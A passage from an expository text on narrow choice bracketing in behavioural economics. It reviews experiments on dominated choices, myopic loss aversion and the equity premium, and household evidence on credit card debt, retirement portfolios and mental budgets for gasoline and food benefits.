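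The second experiment used the same budgets, but students divided the money between two anonymous people. Someone who cares about equality and brackets broadly will give one person $12 and the other nothing in the first part, then give the first person $2 and the other $14 in the second, so that each receives $14 in total. All 10 students whom Ellis and Freeman classed as broad did this. Most of the others divided each part roughly equally, which reduced the total amount the two people received.

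In the third experiment, students bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a formula set their pay:

pay = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)².

The formula pays more for a mixed basket, and it leaves no doubt about tastes, since anyone who wants money will want the largest payment. In one decision, the first shop sold both fruits at 3 tokens each, and the student had 30 tokens to spend. The second shop charged 3 for an apple and 2 for an orange, with a budget of 24. Considering each shop separately, the best choice is 5 apples and 5 oranges from the first and 4 apples and 6 oranges from the second, which together pay about $15.96. Buying only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second gives one more of each fruit and pays $17.56.

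### How many people bracket narrowly

Ellis and Freeman classified students by measuring how far each one's choices were from the predictions of narrow, broad and partial bracketing. Partial bracketing, the mixture described earlier, fits many more patterns of choice than the other two, so they penalized models that could fit more patterns.

In their 2020 version, Ellis and Freeman described 73% of students as narrow, 14% as broad and 5% as partial, and left 9% unclassified. The article that Ellis and Freeman published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 gives 74%, 13% and 6%. The revision moved only a handful of people. A 2023 draft with the same totals as the article breaks them down by experiment:

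| Experiment | Students | Narrow | Broad | Partial | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 99 | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Sharing money between others | 102 | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

These percentages show which model fits each person best, but even the best model can fit loosely. Only 40–43% of students passed the full test for narrow bracketing with up to two small errors, and 0–16% passed the one for broad bracketing. Roughly half passed neither. Narrow bracketing clearly describes these students better than the alternatives do, but it would be too strong to conclude from the study that three-quarters of people are narrow bracketers.

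The shopping experiment gives the clearest evidence about people between fully narrow and fully broad bracketing, because Ellis and Freeman could estimate how much weight each student gave to the separate parts. The best-fitting range included fully narrow bracketing for 64% of students and fully broad bracketing for 24%. No students fell in the middle range, where the weight on the separate parts is between about 25% and 70%.

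Narrow shoppers lost an average of $1.41 and $1.67 in the two decisions with two parts, compared with $0.29 and $0.11 for broad shoppers. In a decision with one part, both groups came within five cents of the best possible pay, so the narrow shoppers were able to use the formula.

Several other explanations for the choices are possible. In the risk experiment, a student who thought that separate rolls determined the outcomes of the two accounts would have chosen much like a narrow bracketer. This belief cannot fully explain the results, because the other two experiments involved no such gambles and narrow bracketing was nearly as common in them. Students may also dislike extreme choices, which broad bracketing often requires here. Ellis and Freeman therefore relaxed their test of broad bracketing to accept choices within two tokens of the extreme. Only 10 of the 99 students in the risk experiment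 passed, about half the rate expected from random choice. Few people chose narrowly in the first part and then adjusted the second to suit it. Only 7 of the 101 shoppers did so in the decision with the two fruit shops.

*Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) raises the possibility that some of the students who failed both tests were narrow bracketers. It notes that Ellis and Freeman's test assumes a person always picks her favorite option in each part, so someone who considers each part alone but wavers between options would fail it. The paper proposes a test that lets choices vary at random, and even lets the same mood affect both parts, as long as the options in one part never influence what the person picks in the other.

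*Analyzing Individual Bracketing Behavior in Risk Aggregation Tasks* (De Giorgi, Omar and Post, 2026) reports less clear-cut results from an experiment that paid people for choices involving pairs of independent gambles. Only a minority bracketed broadly or narrowly throughout. Most bracketed partially, to a degree that varied widely and was related to how risky the gambles were. De Giorgi and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency, not as a rule that people follow to save effort or enjoy their gains separately.

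That conflicts with Ellis and Freeman's finding that people cluster at the two ends. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Ellis and Freeman gave each person only two decisions that could reveal how she bracketed, then looked for the single model that fitted best, so they had little chance of seeing anyone change her approach. Bracketing may also depend on the task, since they found that 2% of people bracketed broadly for risk and 27% for shopping. It seems safer to treat narrow bracketing as something most people do in most of these tasks than as a fixed trait that some people have and others lack.

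### Looking at both decisions is not enough

Ellis and Freeman tested whether people choose narrowly because they never look at the other decision. They ran the risk experiment online with 200 Americans and told half of them to examine both accounts before investing. Separately, they varied whether the two accounts appeared side by side or in different browser tabs. Neither the instruction nor the layout had a detectable effect on bracketing. They classed 84.5% of the participants as narrow and only two people as broad.

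The instruction changed where people looked. Of the 102 people with tabs, 28 opened both tabs before settling on their choices in each two-part decision, and 22 of those 28 had received the instruction. But 21 of the 28 still bracketed narrowly, a proportion similar to that among people who had looked less.

In an online version of the shopping experiment, participants had a calculator for working out their pay. Sixteen of the 46 used it to check at least one basket that they could only get by combining the two shops. Ellis and Freeman classed nine of those 16 as narrow bracketers and three as broad. The nine narrow bracketers had evidently thought about the total but still did not choose the best one.

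Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey also found little benefit from showing decisions together. Moving two decisions from one screen to separate screens, with other questions in between, changed the rate of dominated pairs by less than 10 percentage points, lowering it in one problem and raising it in the other. Listing the combined totals for people did reduce the rate. When decisions are only shown side by side, people have to find the good combinations themselves, and with a budget there can be hundreds to consider. Ellis and Freeman did not try listing the totals, but they suspect that stronger aids than theirs would help.

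### When combining means adding 15 and 15

Finding the best total takes some effort in the budget experiments, and Fallucchi and Kaufmann wanted a case where it takes almost none. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to decode sequences of letters into numbers, a task that workers rated as very tedious. They then measured each worker's *reservation wage*, the lowest extra pay she would accept to decode 15 more sequences.

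Four groups received the offer in different forms. In the main comparison, the average reservation wages were:

| Group | Required work | Offer | Reservation wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Included in the offer | 15 sequences for a total of $6, or 30 for a larger total | $2.88 |
| Narrow | 15 sequences, stated separately | No extra sequences for an extra $4, or 15 extra for more | $2.07 |
| Low | None | Same as for the narrow group | $2.31 |
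| Partial | Included in the offer | 15 sequences for an extra $4, or 30 for more | $2.50 |

Everyone outside the low group faced the same real choice between 15 sequences and 30, for the same total pay. A broad bracketer would want the same amount in any of these groups. But workers who saw the totals wanted 81 cents more than those who saw only the additions, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For an extra $2.50, the average worker in the narrow group would accept a job that the average worker in the broad group would refuse.

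Comparing the low group with the narrow group tests for narrow bracketing. Both groups saw the same offer, but the low group had no required sequences, so anyone who ignored the required work would want the same wage in either group. The average wages they wanted differed by 24 cents, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The narrow group also wanted less than the low group's average of $2.31, which is the opposite of what partial bracketing would produce. Workers who gave some thought to the 15 sequences they already had to do should have wanted more to do another 15.

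The partial group saw total work but not total pay. Their average fell between those of the broad and narrow groups, which suggests that people failed to add up the work and also failed to add up the money. The pattern did not fully hold for a second offer, where the choice was between 30 sequences and 45. The broad group again wanted more than the narrow group ($2.99 against $2.70), but the partial group wanted the least, at $2.43. Fallucchi and Kaufmann suspect that the order of the offers contributed to this result.

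To bracket broadly in this experiment, a worker only had to notice that 15 + 15 = 30 and add $2 to the pay on offer, using numbers that were all on the page. Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that narrow bracketing here is a mistake and not a sensible way to save effort. This bears on whether limits on computation can justify narrow bracketing. They also told workers that the extra sequences would come "after" the required ones, to remind them that they would be tired by then. The reservation wage rose from $2.70 to $2.96 in one comparison, but the evidence for an effect was weak.

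Some caution is needed about the size of these effects, because Fallucchi and Kaufmann dropped the roughly one-quarter of responses that were inconsistent, such as accepting the work at one wage and refusing it at a higher one. They also compared groups, so they cannot say which individuals bracketed narrowly. Nobody in the experiment chose a dominated total, since whether to do more work for more pay is a matter of taste. The experiment is useful because it shows the same neglect of the total in choices that involve no gambles and hardly any arithmetic.

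### Dominated totals outside the laboratory

None of these experiments measures how often people end up with dominated totals in ordinary life. Researchers designed the problems to produce such totals, and the rate depends heavily on the design. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey alone, the rate ranged from 36% to 66% when the decisions were separate.

With real money at stake, 28% of Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory participants chose a dominated total. In Ellis and Freeman's risk experiment, more than 90% of students did so at least once, because almost any moderate way of dividing the two budgets gives up money. Yet the two studies' estimates of the share of people who bracket broadly are similar, at 11% and 13%. The number of dominated totals can therefore vary widely with the decisions people face, even when they bracket in much the same way. Estimating a rate for everyday life would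 require a record of the decisions people actually face and their attitudes to risk.

Rabin and Weizsäcker argue that the laboratory gives a lower bound on how often people bracket narrowly, because their participants saw two simple decisions on one sheet and were explicitly invited to consider both, whereas most decisions in life come further apart. This is plausible, but it leaves open how often narrow bracketing does serious damage. People outside the laboratory may also have more time, advice and experience. The experiments offered little of these, although Ellis and Freeman found that shoppers came slightly closer to broad bracketing in their second two-part decision than in their first.

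The experiments also didn't test large real losses. Participants who could lose real money stood to lose only a few pounds, and those who faced losses of $1,000 were only imagining them. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory, raising the imaginary stakes a hundredfold increased the share of dominated pairs from 34% to 54%, so there is no sign that large sums make people combine their decisions. But a person with $1,000 of her own money at risk might take more care than someone filling in a questionnaire.

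## Repeated gambles and how often results are evaluated

Narrow bracketing can also be costly when a person repeatedly turns down the same favorable gamble. The standard example comes from *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), by the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they could pick the side, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused, saying "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain." But he said he would accept a hundred such bets, because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead.

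He was right about the odds. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average, and he would lose money overall only if he won fewer than 34 of them, which has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of happening.

### One bet and many bets

The colleague's reason for refusing is a plain statement of *loss aversion*, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The economists Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, show that it can explain both of his answers. Suppose that each dollar lost counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained. One bet is then worth

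½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = 100 − 125 = −25,

so he refuses it. Two bets have a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. Judged together, they are worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = 100 + 50 − 125 = +25.

He values the same two bets at −50 when he judges them separately. The difference comes from the cases in which he wins one bet and loses the other. If he adds up the results first, he sees a gain of $100 and no loss, whereas the $100 loss counts in full if he judges each bet alone. He values a series of a hundred bets at almost 5,000 when he considers the total, and at −2,500 when he considers the bets one at a time.

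The calculation does not fit the real colleague exactly, since Samuelson reports that he also refused to bet on two tosses. To refuse two, he would have had to weight losses more than three times as heavily as gains. Most people probably weight losses less heavily. In a meta-analysis of published estimates, Brown, Imai and colleagues put the average weight between 1.8 and 2.1. At those weights, a single bet is worth between +10 and −5, so a typical person would be close to indifferent about one bet but should still be keen on a hundred.

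### Why refusing every bet is not a dominated choice

Someone who refuses a hundred of these bets, one after another, gives up $5,000 on average. That is far more than the $10 at stake in the 1981 problem, yet her total is not dominated, because refusing guarantees that she ends up with at least $0, while accepting all the bets would give her about a 99.96% chance of that. Samuelson points out that she could lose $10,000 by accepting, and that a person with barely enough to live on might refuse to risk any loss, however unlikely.

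Her total is therefore suboptimal but not dominated. Ending up with that total would still be a mistake for Samuelson's colleague, because he said he would accept the whole series. Managers who each turn down a good but risky project can cost a company money in the same way.

The same loss aversion can produce a dominated total if the decisions differ from one another. Suppose she refuses Samuelson's bet and then, in a separate decision, chooses between a sure $140 and a coin flip that pays $0 or $300. She cannot lose money on the flip, so she values it at its average of $150 and takes it, ending up with $0 or $300. If she had accepted Samuelson's bet and taken the $140, she would have had $40 or $340 at the same odds. Repeated offers of Samuelson's bet alone cannot lead her to a dominated total, because refusing them all never loses money, while accepting any of them could.

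### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson thought his colleague's mistake was to accept the hundred bets. Suppose the colleague has made 99 of them and can decide whether to make the last. If he would refuse a single bet at whatever wealth he then has, he should refuse this one. That makes the 99th bet effectively the last, so he should refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility must refuse the series if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during it. For a hundred bets, those levels run from $10,000 below his present wealth to $20,000 above it. Benartzi and Thaler add that Maya Bar-Hillel and Amos Tversky proved that, under the same condition, accepting the series violates dominance. This is dominance in terms of his own preferences, not amounts of money. Whatever the first 99 bets bring, he would rather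 stop than make another, so he prefers 99 bets to 100 in every case.

The condition is much stronger than it looks. A CARA chooser can meet it, because her attitude to a bet does not depend on her wealth. With r = 0.005, she values one bet at about −$1.65 and a hundred at −$165, so she would pay $165 to avoid a series that gains $5,000 on average and almost never loses money. Few people would do that, so few people who refuse one bet can have preferences like hers. Samuelson warns in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly, because someone who would accept single bets if she were richer may do well to accept a long series now.

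Whether a loss-averse person meets the condition depends on the point from which she measures gains and losses. If she measures them from her wealth before the first toss, with the same weight of 2.5 on losses, she refuses a toss only when she is within about $33 of that starting point. When she is $500 ahead, for example, another toss leaves her $400 or $700 ahead, so she sees no loss and wants to take it. The condition therefore fails, and she can refuse one bet and accept a hundred without contradicting herself. If she instead measures from her current wealth before each toss, she faces the same choice every time and refuses every toss, so the condition holds.

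Samuelson had a stronger objection to the argument from near certainty. A high chance of winning does not by itself make a gamble good. Few people would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, although they would probably win. He also thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that covers twice as many ships doubles its maximum loss, and the risk to each of the company's owners falls only if more owners share it. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. These would gain $50 on average, with the same small chance of an overall loss, and could never cost him more than $100.

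### Myopic loss aversion

An investor faces something like Samuelson's bet every time she checks how her shares have done. Benartzi and Thaler use an example in which stocks return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%. If returns follow a normal distribution and add up from year to year, an investor who checks monthly will see a loss about 45% of the time. That falls to 34% with yearly checks and 10% with one check every ten years. An investor who weighs losses more heavily than gains will therefore find the same stocks less attractive if she checks them often.

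Benartzi and Thaler call the combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation *myopic loss aversion*. The *evaluation period* is the length of time over which an investor adds up her returns before judging them, and it can be much shorter than her planning horizon. A person saving for retirement in 30 years may feel each quarterly statement as a gain or a loss, which amounts to bracketing narrowly over time.

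They proposed this as a solution to the *equity premium puzzle*, the question of why stocks have earned so much more than safer investments. From 1926, American stocks returned about 7% a year after inflation, while short-term government debt returned less than 1%. Ordinary risk aversion could explain this gap only if investors were so timid that they would be indifferent between a sure $51,209 to spend and an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000.

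To estimate the evaluation period, Benartzi and Thaler drew thousands of simulated returns from the monthly record for 1926 to 1990. They scored these returns with *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, using its published estimates, which include a loss weight of 2.25. Stocks and bonds were equally attractive at an evaluation period of 9 to 13 months, depending on the comparison, and their preferred estimate was 11 to 12 months. An investor who evaluated her portfolio yearly would want to hold about half of it in stocks, close to what many American savers and pension funds held.

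They also calculated how large the gap between stocks and bonds would need to be if investors evaluated their portfolios less often:

| Evaluation period | Extra yearly return needed on stocks |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5% |
| 2 years | 4.65% |
| 5 years | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 2.0% |
| 20 years | 1.4% |

The simulation finds the evaluation period that would make the theory fit, but it does not measure how often people evaluate their portfolios. Benartzi and Thaler argue that a year is plausible because people file taxes and receive their most complete reports annually. The estimate also depends somewhat on the model's assumptions. With a loss weight of 2.25 but no other features of prospect theory, the period falls to 8 months, and raising the weight to 2.77 brings it back to 12. The lower weights in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis would imply a period shorter than 8 months.

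### Betting on one round or three

Gneezy and Potters (1997) varied the evaluation period directly in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*. Dutch students played nine rounds of a lottery. In each round, a student received some money and could bet any part of it, with one chance in three of winning 2.5 times her stake and two chances in three of losing it. Half the students chose a bet before every round and saw the result immediately. The others set one bet for three rounds at a time and then learned the results of all three.

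A single round loses money two times in three, but three equal bets lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens about 30% of the time. As myopic loss aversion predicts, students who chose for three rounds at once bet more of their money (67.4%) than students who chose one round at a time (50.5%).

Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, expected the effect to shrink among people who handle risk for a living. They repeated the experiment with 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, including some clerks and exchange employees, and with 64 American students. They paid the floor workers four times as much per unit so that the stakes would matter to them. The average bets, as a percentage of the money available, were:

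| Participants | One round at a time | Three rounds at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Students (Gneezy and Potters) | 50.5% | 67.4% |
| Students (Haigh and List) | 50.9% | 62.5% |
| Traders (Haigh and List) | 45.6% | 74.3% |

The effect was larger among the traders than among the students. It persisted when traders bet their earnings from the first nine rounds. They risked about 39% of this money when they chose one round at a time and 60% when they chose for three. *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003) found a similar effect on prices when participants traded with one another. They paid more for risky assets if they received results and made decisions less often.

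These experiments provide strong evidence that grouping rounds increases risk-taking, but weaker evidence that loss aversion is the reason. Haigh and List calculate that a person who simply gives losses more weight than gains will bet on a single round if that weight is below 1.25, and on three rounds together if it is below 1.56. Someone with a weight of 2.5 should bet nothing in either case. The simplest version of the theory therefore predicts a difference only for people with weights between 1.25 and 1.56, well below the usual estimates of loss aversion.

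### Traders in their normal work

In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) tested currency traders who did not know they were in an experiment. The traders had signed up to try a new trading platform for two weeks. Each started with £1 million in play money and earned £1 of credit for every £500 of profit. They could buy and sell a fund linked to the US dollar whenever they liked. One group saw the fund's price updated every second, and the other saw it updated every four hours.

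Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders who saw prices frequently held 27.4% of their portfolios in the fund, compared with 36.4% for those who saw them infrequently. The second group earned 53% higher profits.

Much of the profit gap came from the fund's unusually high returns. Larson and colleagues designed it to rise on average, and past prices suggested a typical gain of 17% over two weeks. One exceptional week raised the average gain to 236%, so traders who held more of the fund earned far more. The comparison also covers only about 150 professionals who made at least one trade. Of the 342 people who registered, 35% never logged in. Because people dropped out after being assigned to groups, the remaining traders in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

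The traders also did not know the fund's expected return and had to learn it from the fund's prices. The gap between the full groups became clear only in the last three days. The average trader saw about 1,555 prices in one group and about 14 in the other, so the groups may have formed different beliefs about the fund as well as felt its losses differently.

### Tests with more realistic investments

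Unlike most investments, the lottery in the student experiments can wipe out a stake in one round. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds for a year, then paid each person the final value of their portfolio. They also paid half the participants to view their returns every week and the other half to do so every six months.

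The estimated effect of viewing returns less often on the share that people initially put into stocks was −0.03 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 3.6 points. By contrast, Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Schwartz found an increase of 28.7 points in a 1997 laboratory experiment when they showed people yearly returns instead of monthly ones.

Participants did respond to the treatment, since those in the weekly group logged in about 61 times during the year, compared with 18 times in the six-monthly group. Beshears and colleagues also found no clear effect among the 47% of participants who refused an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5, who were the most likely to be loss averse and to bracket narrowly.

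They varied the display in other ways, with equally little effect on total investment in stocks. Showing the return on the whole portfolio instead of on each fund made no significant difference. Graphs of past five-year returns, instead of one-year returns, raised investment in American stocks by 4.2 points but lowered investment in foreign stocks by 6.2. American stocks compared better with foreign ones over longer periods, because foreign stocks had earned very high returns in their best single years. Aggregating returns can therefore change which risks look attractive without making people more willing to take risks overall.

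Beshears and colleagues ran a second experiment to find the reason. They first reproduced the original effect with Gneezy and Potters's lottery. The effect disappeared when they changed the possible results to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%. It also disappeared with the original lottery when participants had to wait a week between rounds, or three weeks to see their combined results.

In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) suspected that many earlier studies had too few participants to detect a smaller effect. They tested 2,245 students in six versions of the experiment and found that students took more risk in all six when they chose for three rounds at a time. In the version closest to ordinary investing, gains were 25% and losses 10%, money carried over between rounds, and the experiment ran for 30 rounds. In this version, students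 who chose for three rounds at a time invested 12 percentage points more of their balance. The effect was statistically significant in 99.8% of the 13,824 ways the researchers analyzed the data.

This makes it unlikely that the effect depends on extreme gains and losses. But having too few participants cannot explain the result of the year-long experiment, which was precise enough to rule out all but a small increase. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest other explanations, including the choice among four named funds and the long gaps between decisions. They did not test whether the effect persists when decisions are far apart, because their own participants finished in about ten minutes.

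Other attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Schwaiger and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Schwaiger and Hueber that found the effect with the original lottery only among the more attentive online workers. The effect did not appear in a version with even odds.

### Seeing results and making decisions

In Gneezy and Potters's design, people who receive results less often also make fewer decisions, and these two changes can have different effects. Larson and colleagues varied only how often traders saw prices and let both groups trade at any time. Their finding suggests that how often people see information can matter on its own.

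Experiments that separate how often people see results from how freely they can change their investments mostly find that the freedom to change matters more. *An experimental analysis of myopic loss aversion* (2014) found that the timing of decisions and the freedom to change an investment explained most of the difference in behavior, while the frequency of results explained little. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, reached the same conclusion from two much larger studies.

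That could explain the result of the year-long experiment with mutual funds, where everyone could change their investments on any day and only the display of returns differed. It less easily explains the second experiment by Beshears and colleagues. People in the infrequent group of that experiment also had to commit to several rounds at once, yet they took no more risk when the gains and losses were moderate.

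If the number of decisions matters most, these experiments are closer to the 1981 problem than the name "myopic loss aversion" suggests. A student who sets one bet for three rounds has to choose for all three together, while a student who bets each round can treat it as the only one. Schwaiger and colleagues cite Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) for the idea that committing to several rounds makes people think further ahead. They also report a 2013 study by Alexander Klos in which asking people to estimate their total return made the effect much weaker. An investor who stops checking her account but can still sell every day may therefore gain less than one who decides in advance how to handle a whole series of risks.

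## What separate decisions cost households, workers and investors

Household debt gives some of the clearest evidence outside the laboratory of what separate decisions cost, because anyone can calculate the loss from the balances and interest rates without knowing how the borrower feels about risk. Suppose a woman has $3,000 in a savings account that pays 1% and owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 20%. Over a year she earns $30 in interest and pays $600, a net loss of $570. She could avoid that loss by using the savings to clear the card. But neither account looks like a mistake on its own, because having some savings is sensible and she can afford the card payments.

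### Savings beside expensive debt

In *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?* (2001), the economists Gross and Souleles used the records of several hundred thousand American card accounts to draw attention to people who carry card debt while keeping money in the bank. According to *Elastic Plastic*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, more than 90% of people with card debt had some money in checking or savings accounts, and a third had more than a month's income there. In a later draft, the economist Erkki Vihriälä puts the share of American households with substantial amounts of both at around 30%.

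Gathergood and Weber (2014), in *Self-control, financial literacy & the co-holding puzzle*, estimated the cost in Britain from a 2010 survey of 2,584 households. After setting aside a month's disposable income from each household's savings for ordinary bills, they found that about 12% of households still had savings while paying interest on debt. On average, these households could have repaid £3,800 at once, which would have saved them about £650 a year. One in five was losing £1,000 a year.

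If savings did nothing but earn interest, all of these totals would be dominated. The usual reason for keeping cash is to cover emergencies, but a credit card can pay for many of those too. If the woman uses her savings to clear her card and her car breaks down six months later, she can charge a $3,000 repair to the card. She then has the same debt as if she had kept her savings and spent them on the car, and she has saved about $285 in the meantime.

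Keeping her savings is worth the $570 only if she might have to pay for something she can't put on the card. Many landlords and mortgage lenders do not take cards, and a bank may cut her credit limit after she pays off the balance or when she loses her job. If there is a 5% chance each year that she will urgently need $3,000 and be unable to borrow it, keeping the cash is worthwhile on average only if it would prevent at least $11,400 of harm when that happens ($570 divided by 0.05). Avoiding an eviction might be worth that much, so holding both savings and card debt is not strictly dominated, though it is probably a poor choice for many people.

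Gathergood and Weber found little sign that households with both savings and debt faced unusual risks to their income. About 9% of them expected to become unemployed, compared with 8% of the whole sample. They also earned more than average and did slightly better on three questions about interest, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why most of them held both.

However, they were more likely to call themselves impulsive spenders (22%, against 13% of the whole sample and 7% of those with savings but no debt). This fits a second reply, that separate accounts help with self-control. Gathergood and Weber take the idea from a model by Bertaut and colleagues, in which one member of a couple, or one side of a single person, is an "accountant" who controls the savings, and the other is a "shopper" who has only the card. The accountant leaves the card close to its limit because paying off $3,000 would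 give the shopper another $3,000 to spend.

This precaution would be expensive for a typical cardholder. In Gross and Souleles's data, each extra $1,000 of available credit led people to borrow about $130 more. At that rate, the woman would run up $390 of new debt if she cleared the card, and she would be paying $570 a year to prevent it. The precaution makes more sense for someone near her credit limit, since such people responded most strongly to extra credit in the same data.

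She could also restrain the shopper at no cost by paying off the debt and asking the bank for a lower limit, but she would then have neither cash nor credit in an emergency. The best case for holding both savings and debt therefore depends on both replies. The survey cannot show how many people have such a plan. Impulsive people might also end up with savings and debt because they overspend on their cards and never think of using their savings to pay off the debt. Gathergood and Weber say their results support the accountant–shopper model but do not settle the matter.

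### Dividing repayments between cards

Suppose someone has already decided how much to repay this month and only has to divide it between two credit cards. The cheapest method is to make the minimum payment on both and put the rest toward the card with the higher interest rate until it is clear. If she owes £2,000 at 23% and £2,000 at 17%, every £100 she pays toward the 17% card instead of the 23% card costs her about £6 over the next year. However patient or cautious she is, she pays the same amount today and owes more later, which is about as close to a dominated outcome as everyday decisions come.

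Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, examined how people in Britain divide repayments between their credit cards. They had two years of records for 1.4 million people from five card companies, and could link the cards each person held. Their main sample covers months in which someone owed money on two cards and had some freedom to move payments between them. The two cards' interest rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average.

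| Share going to the card with the higher rate | Cheapest division | Actual division |
|---|---|---|
| All repayments | 70.7% | 51.2% |
| Repayments above the required minimum | 97.1% | 51.5% |

People sent 19.5% of their monthly repayments to the wrong card, which was about 46% of what they paid above the minimum. Gathergood and colleagues note that an earlier study of Mexican cardholders put the second share at 50%.

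If people moved as much debt as possible to their cheapest card without exceeding its limit, those with two cards would save an estimated average of £65 a year in interest, and those with five would save £248. The tenth with the most to gain would save at least £167 with two cards and £927 with five. Moving whole balances is a bigger change than redirecting a month's payment, but in a simulation, people with two cards saved a similar amount within 12 months just by dividing their repayments better.

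These averages leave out people who had no lasting debt or who paid only the minimum on both cards. When Gathergood and colleagues included everyone with two cards, the average saving fell to about a third. On the other hand, the records omit cards from other companies and savings that people could have used to repay the debt.

People did not seem to misallocate their payments because too little money was at stake to justify the effort. They misallocated about the same share when the interest rates were 15 percentage points apart as when they were close, and did no better when they were repaying as much as £800 a month. Having both bills due at about the same time should have made it easier to treat them as one decision, but it did not help. Seeing two decisions side by side had not helped Ellis and Freeman's participants either.

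Most people seem to have divided their payments according to how much they owed on each card. Under a rule that Gathergood and colleagues call *balance matching*, someone who owes 60% of her debt on one card puts 60% of her payments toward that card. Balances averaged £2,200 on the higher-rate card and £2,054 on the other, so this rule would send about 52% of payments to the higher-rate card. An equal split would give almost the same average share, but balance matching predicted individual payments better on most measures.

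*How Do Americans Repay Their Debt?*, a follow-up by the same economists, looked for the pattern in credit records. The records do not include interest rates, so they cannot show how much the pattern costs Americans.

### Two accounts for one retirement

Separate decisions about investments are harder to judge, since a riskier portfolio may suit some people. In *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice* (2009), the economists James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian used a change in one American company's retirement plan to test whether employees considered all their retirement money together. At first, new members of the plan chose how to invest their own contributions, while the company chose how to invest the matching contributions it added. After the change, new members chose both at the same time.

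Under the first rule, employees ignored the match when they invested their own money. They divided their own contributions the same way later employees divided their contributions and the match combined. The two groups therefore ended up with very different total portfolios, although they apparently wanted much the same thing.

Suppose an employee wants a fifth of her retirement money in company stock. She saves $100 a month, and the company adds $50, all of it in its own stock. If she considers only her own $100, she puts $20 into company stock and ends up with $70 of it out of $150, or 47%. If she considered the total, she would buy none, because the company's $50 is already 33% of it.

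When an employee holds extra stock in her own company as part of her retirement savings, her combined position is suboptimal but not dominated, because the extra stock will leave her better off if the company does very well. Most advisers would still call it a mistake, since she could lose her job and much of her retirement money at the same time. Nobody can estimate the mistake's cost in dollars without knowing how much she dislikes that risk.

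The rule change is a good test of bracketing because the later employees show what people choose when they have to consider both accounts. The two groups joined at different times, so their tastes might have differed, but it would be quite a coincidence if tastes had changed by just enough to make the earlier employees' own accounts match the later employees' totals.

### Gas money and food money

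Many people keep separate mental budgets for food, fuel and entertainment, which can lead them to spend sparingly in one shop and freely in the next. Economists usually assume instead that money is *fungible*, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to its owner whatever its source or use.

Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, used gasoline purchases to test the assumption that households treat money as fungible. A typical American household bought about 1,183 gallons of gasoline a year. If every grade goes up by $1 a gallon, a household that keeps buying the same quantity is in the same financial position as if prices had stayed the same and its income had fallen by $1,183. It should therefore choose the same grade in both cases.

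Among 61,494 households at one American retailer, the share of gasoline purchases that were of regular, the cheapest grade, rose by 1.4 percentage points when gasoline rose by $1 a gallon. In Hastings and Shapiro's main estimate, households reacted 15 times as strongly to money lost through higher gasoline prices as to the same amount lost in other ways. In late 2008, the financial crisis made people poorer but also made gasoline cheaper, and households switched to better grades.

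Higher gasoline prices did not make the same households choose cheaper brands of orange juice or milk. A shopper might therefore refuse a better grade of gasoline that costs $1.50 more and is worth $2 more to her, then pay $1.50 extra for a brand of juice worth only $1.60 more to her. Buying the better gasoline and the cheaper juice would have cost the same and left her 40 cents better off.

Losses of this kind are tiny. Hastings and Shapiro estimate that households would have chosen a different grade of gasoline in only 0.6% of purchases if they had treated money as fungible. Each household made about 170 purchases in a little over three years, so roughly one of them would have been different. If two grades are 10 cents a gallon apart, the choice changes the price of a 15-gallon fill by $1.50. Many cars gain little or nothing from the more expensive grades, so some people who switched to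 regular were probably better off.

Mental budgets affect more money when people receive food benefits. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which gives poorer American households a monthly sum to spend only on groceries. Most recipients would spend more than that sum on food anyway, so the benefit is as good as cash to them. A household that spends $400 a month on food and receives $200 in benefits can buy the same food as before and spend the $200 of cash it saves on anything it likes.

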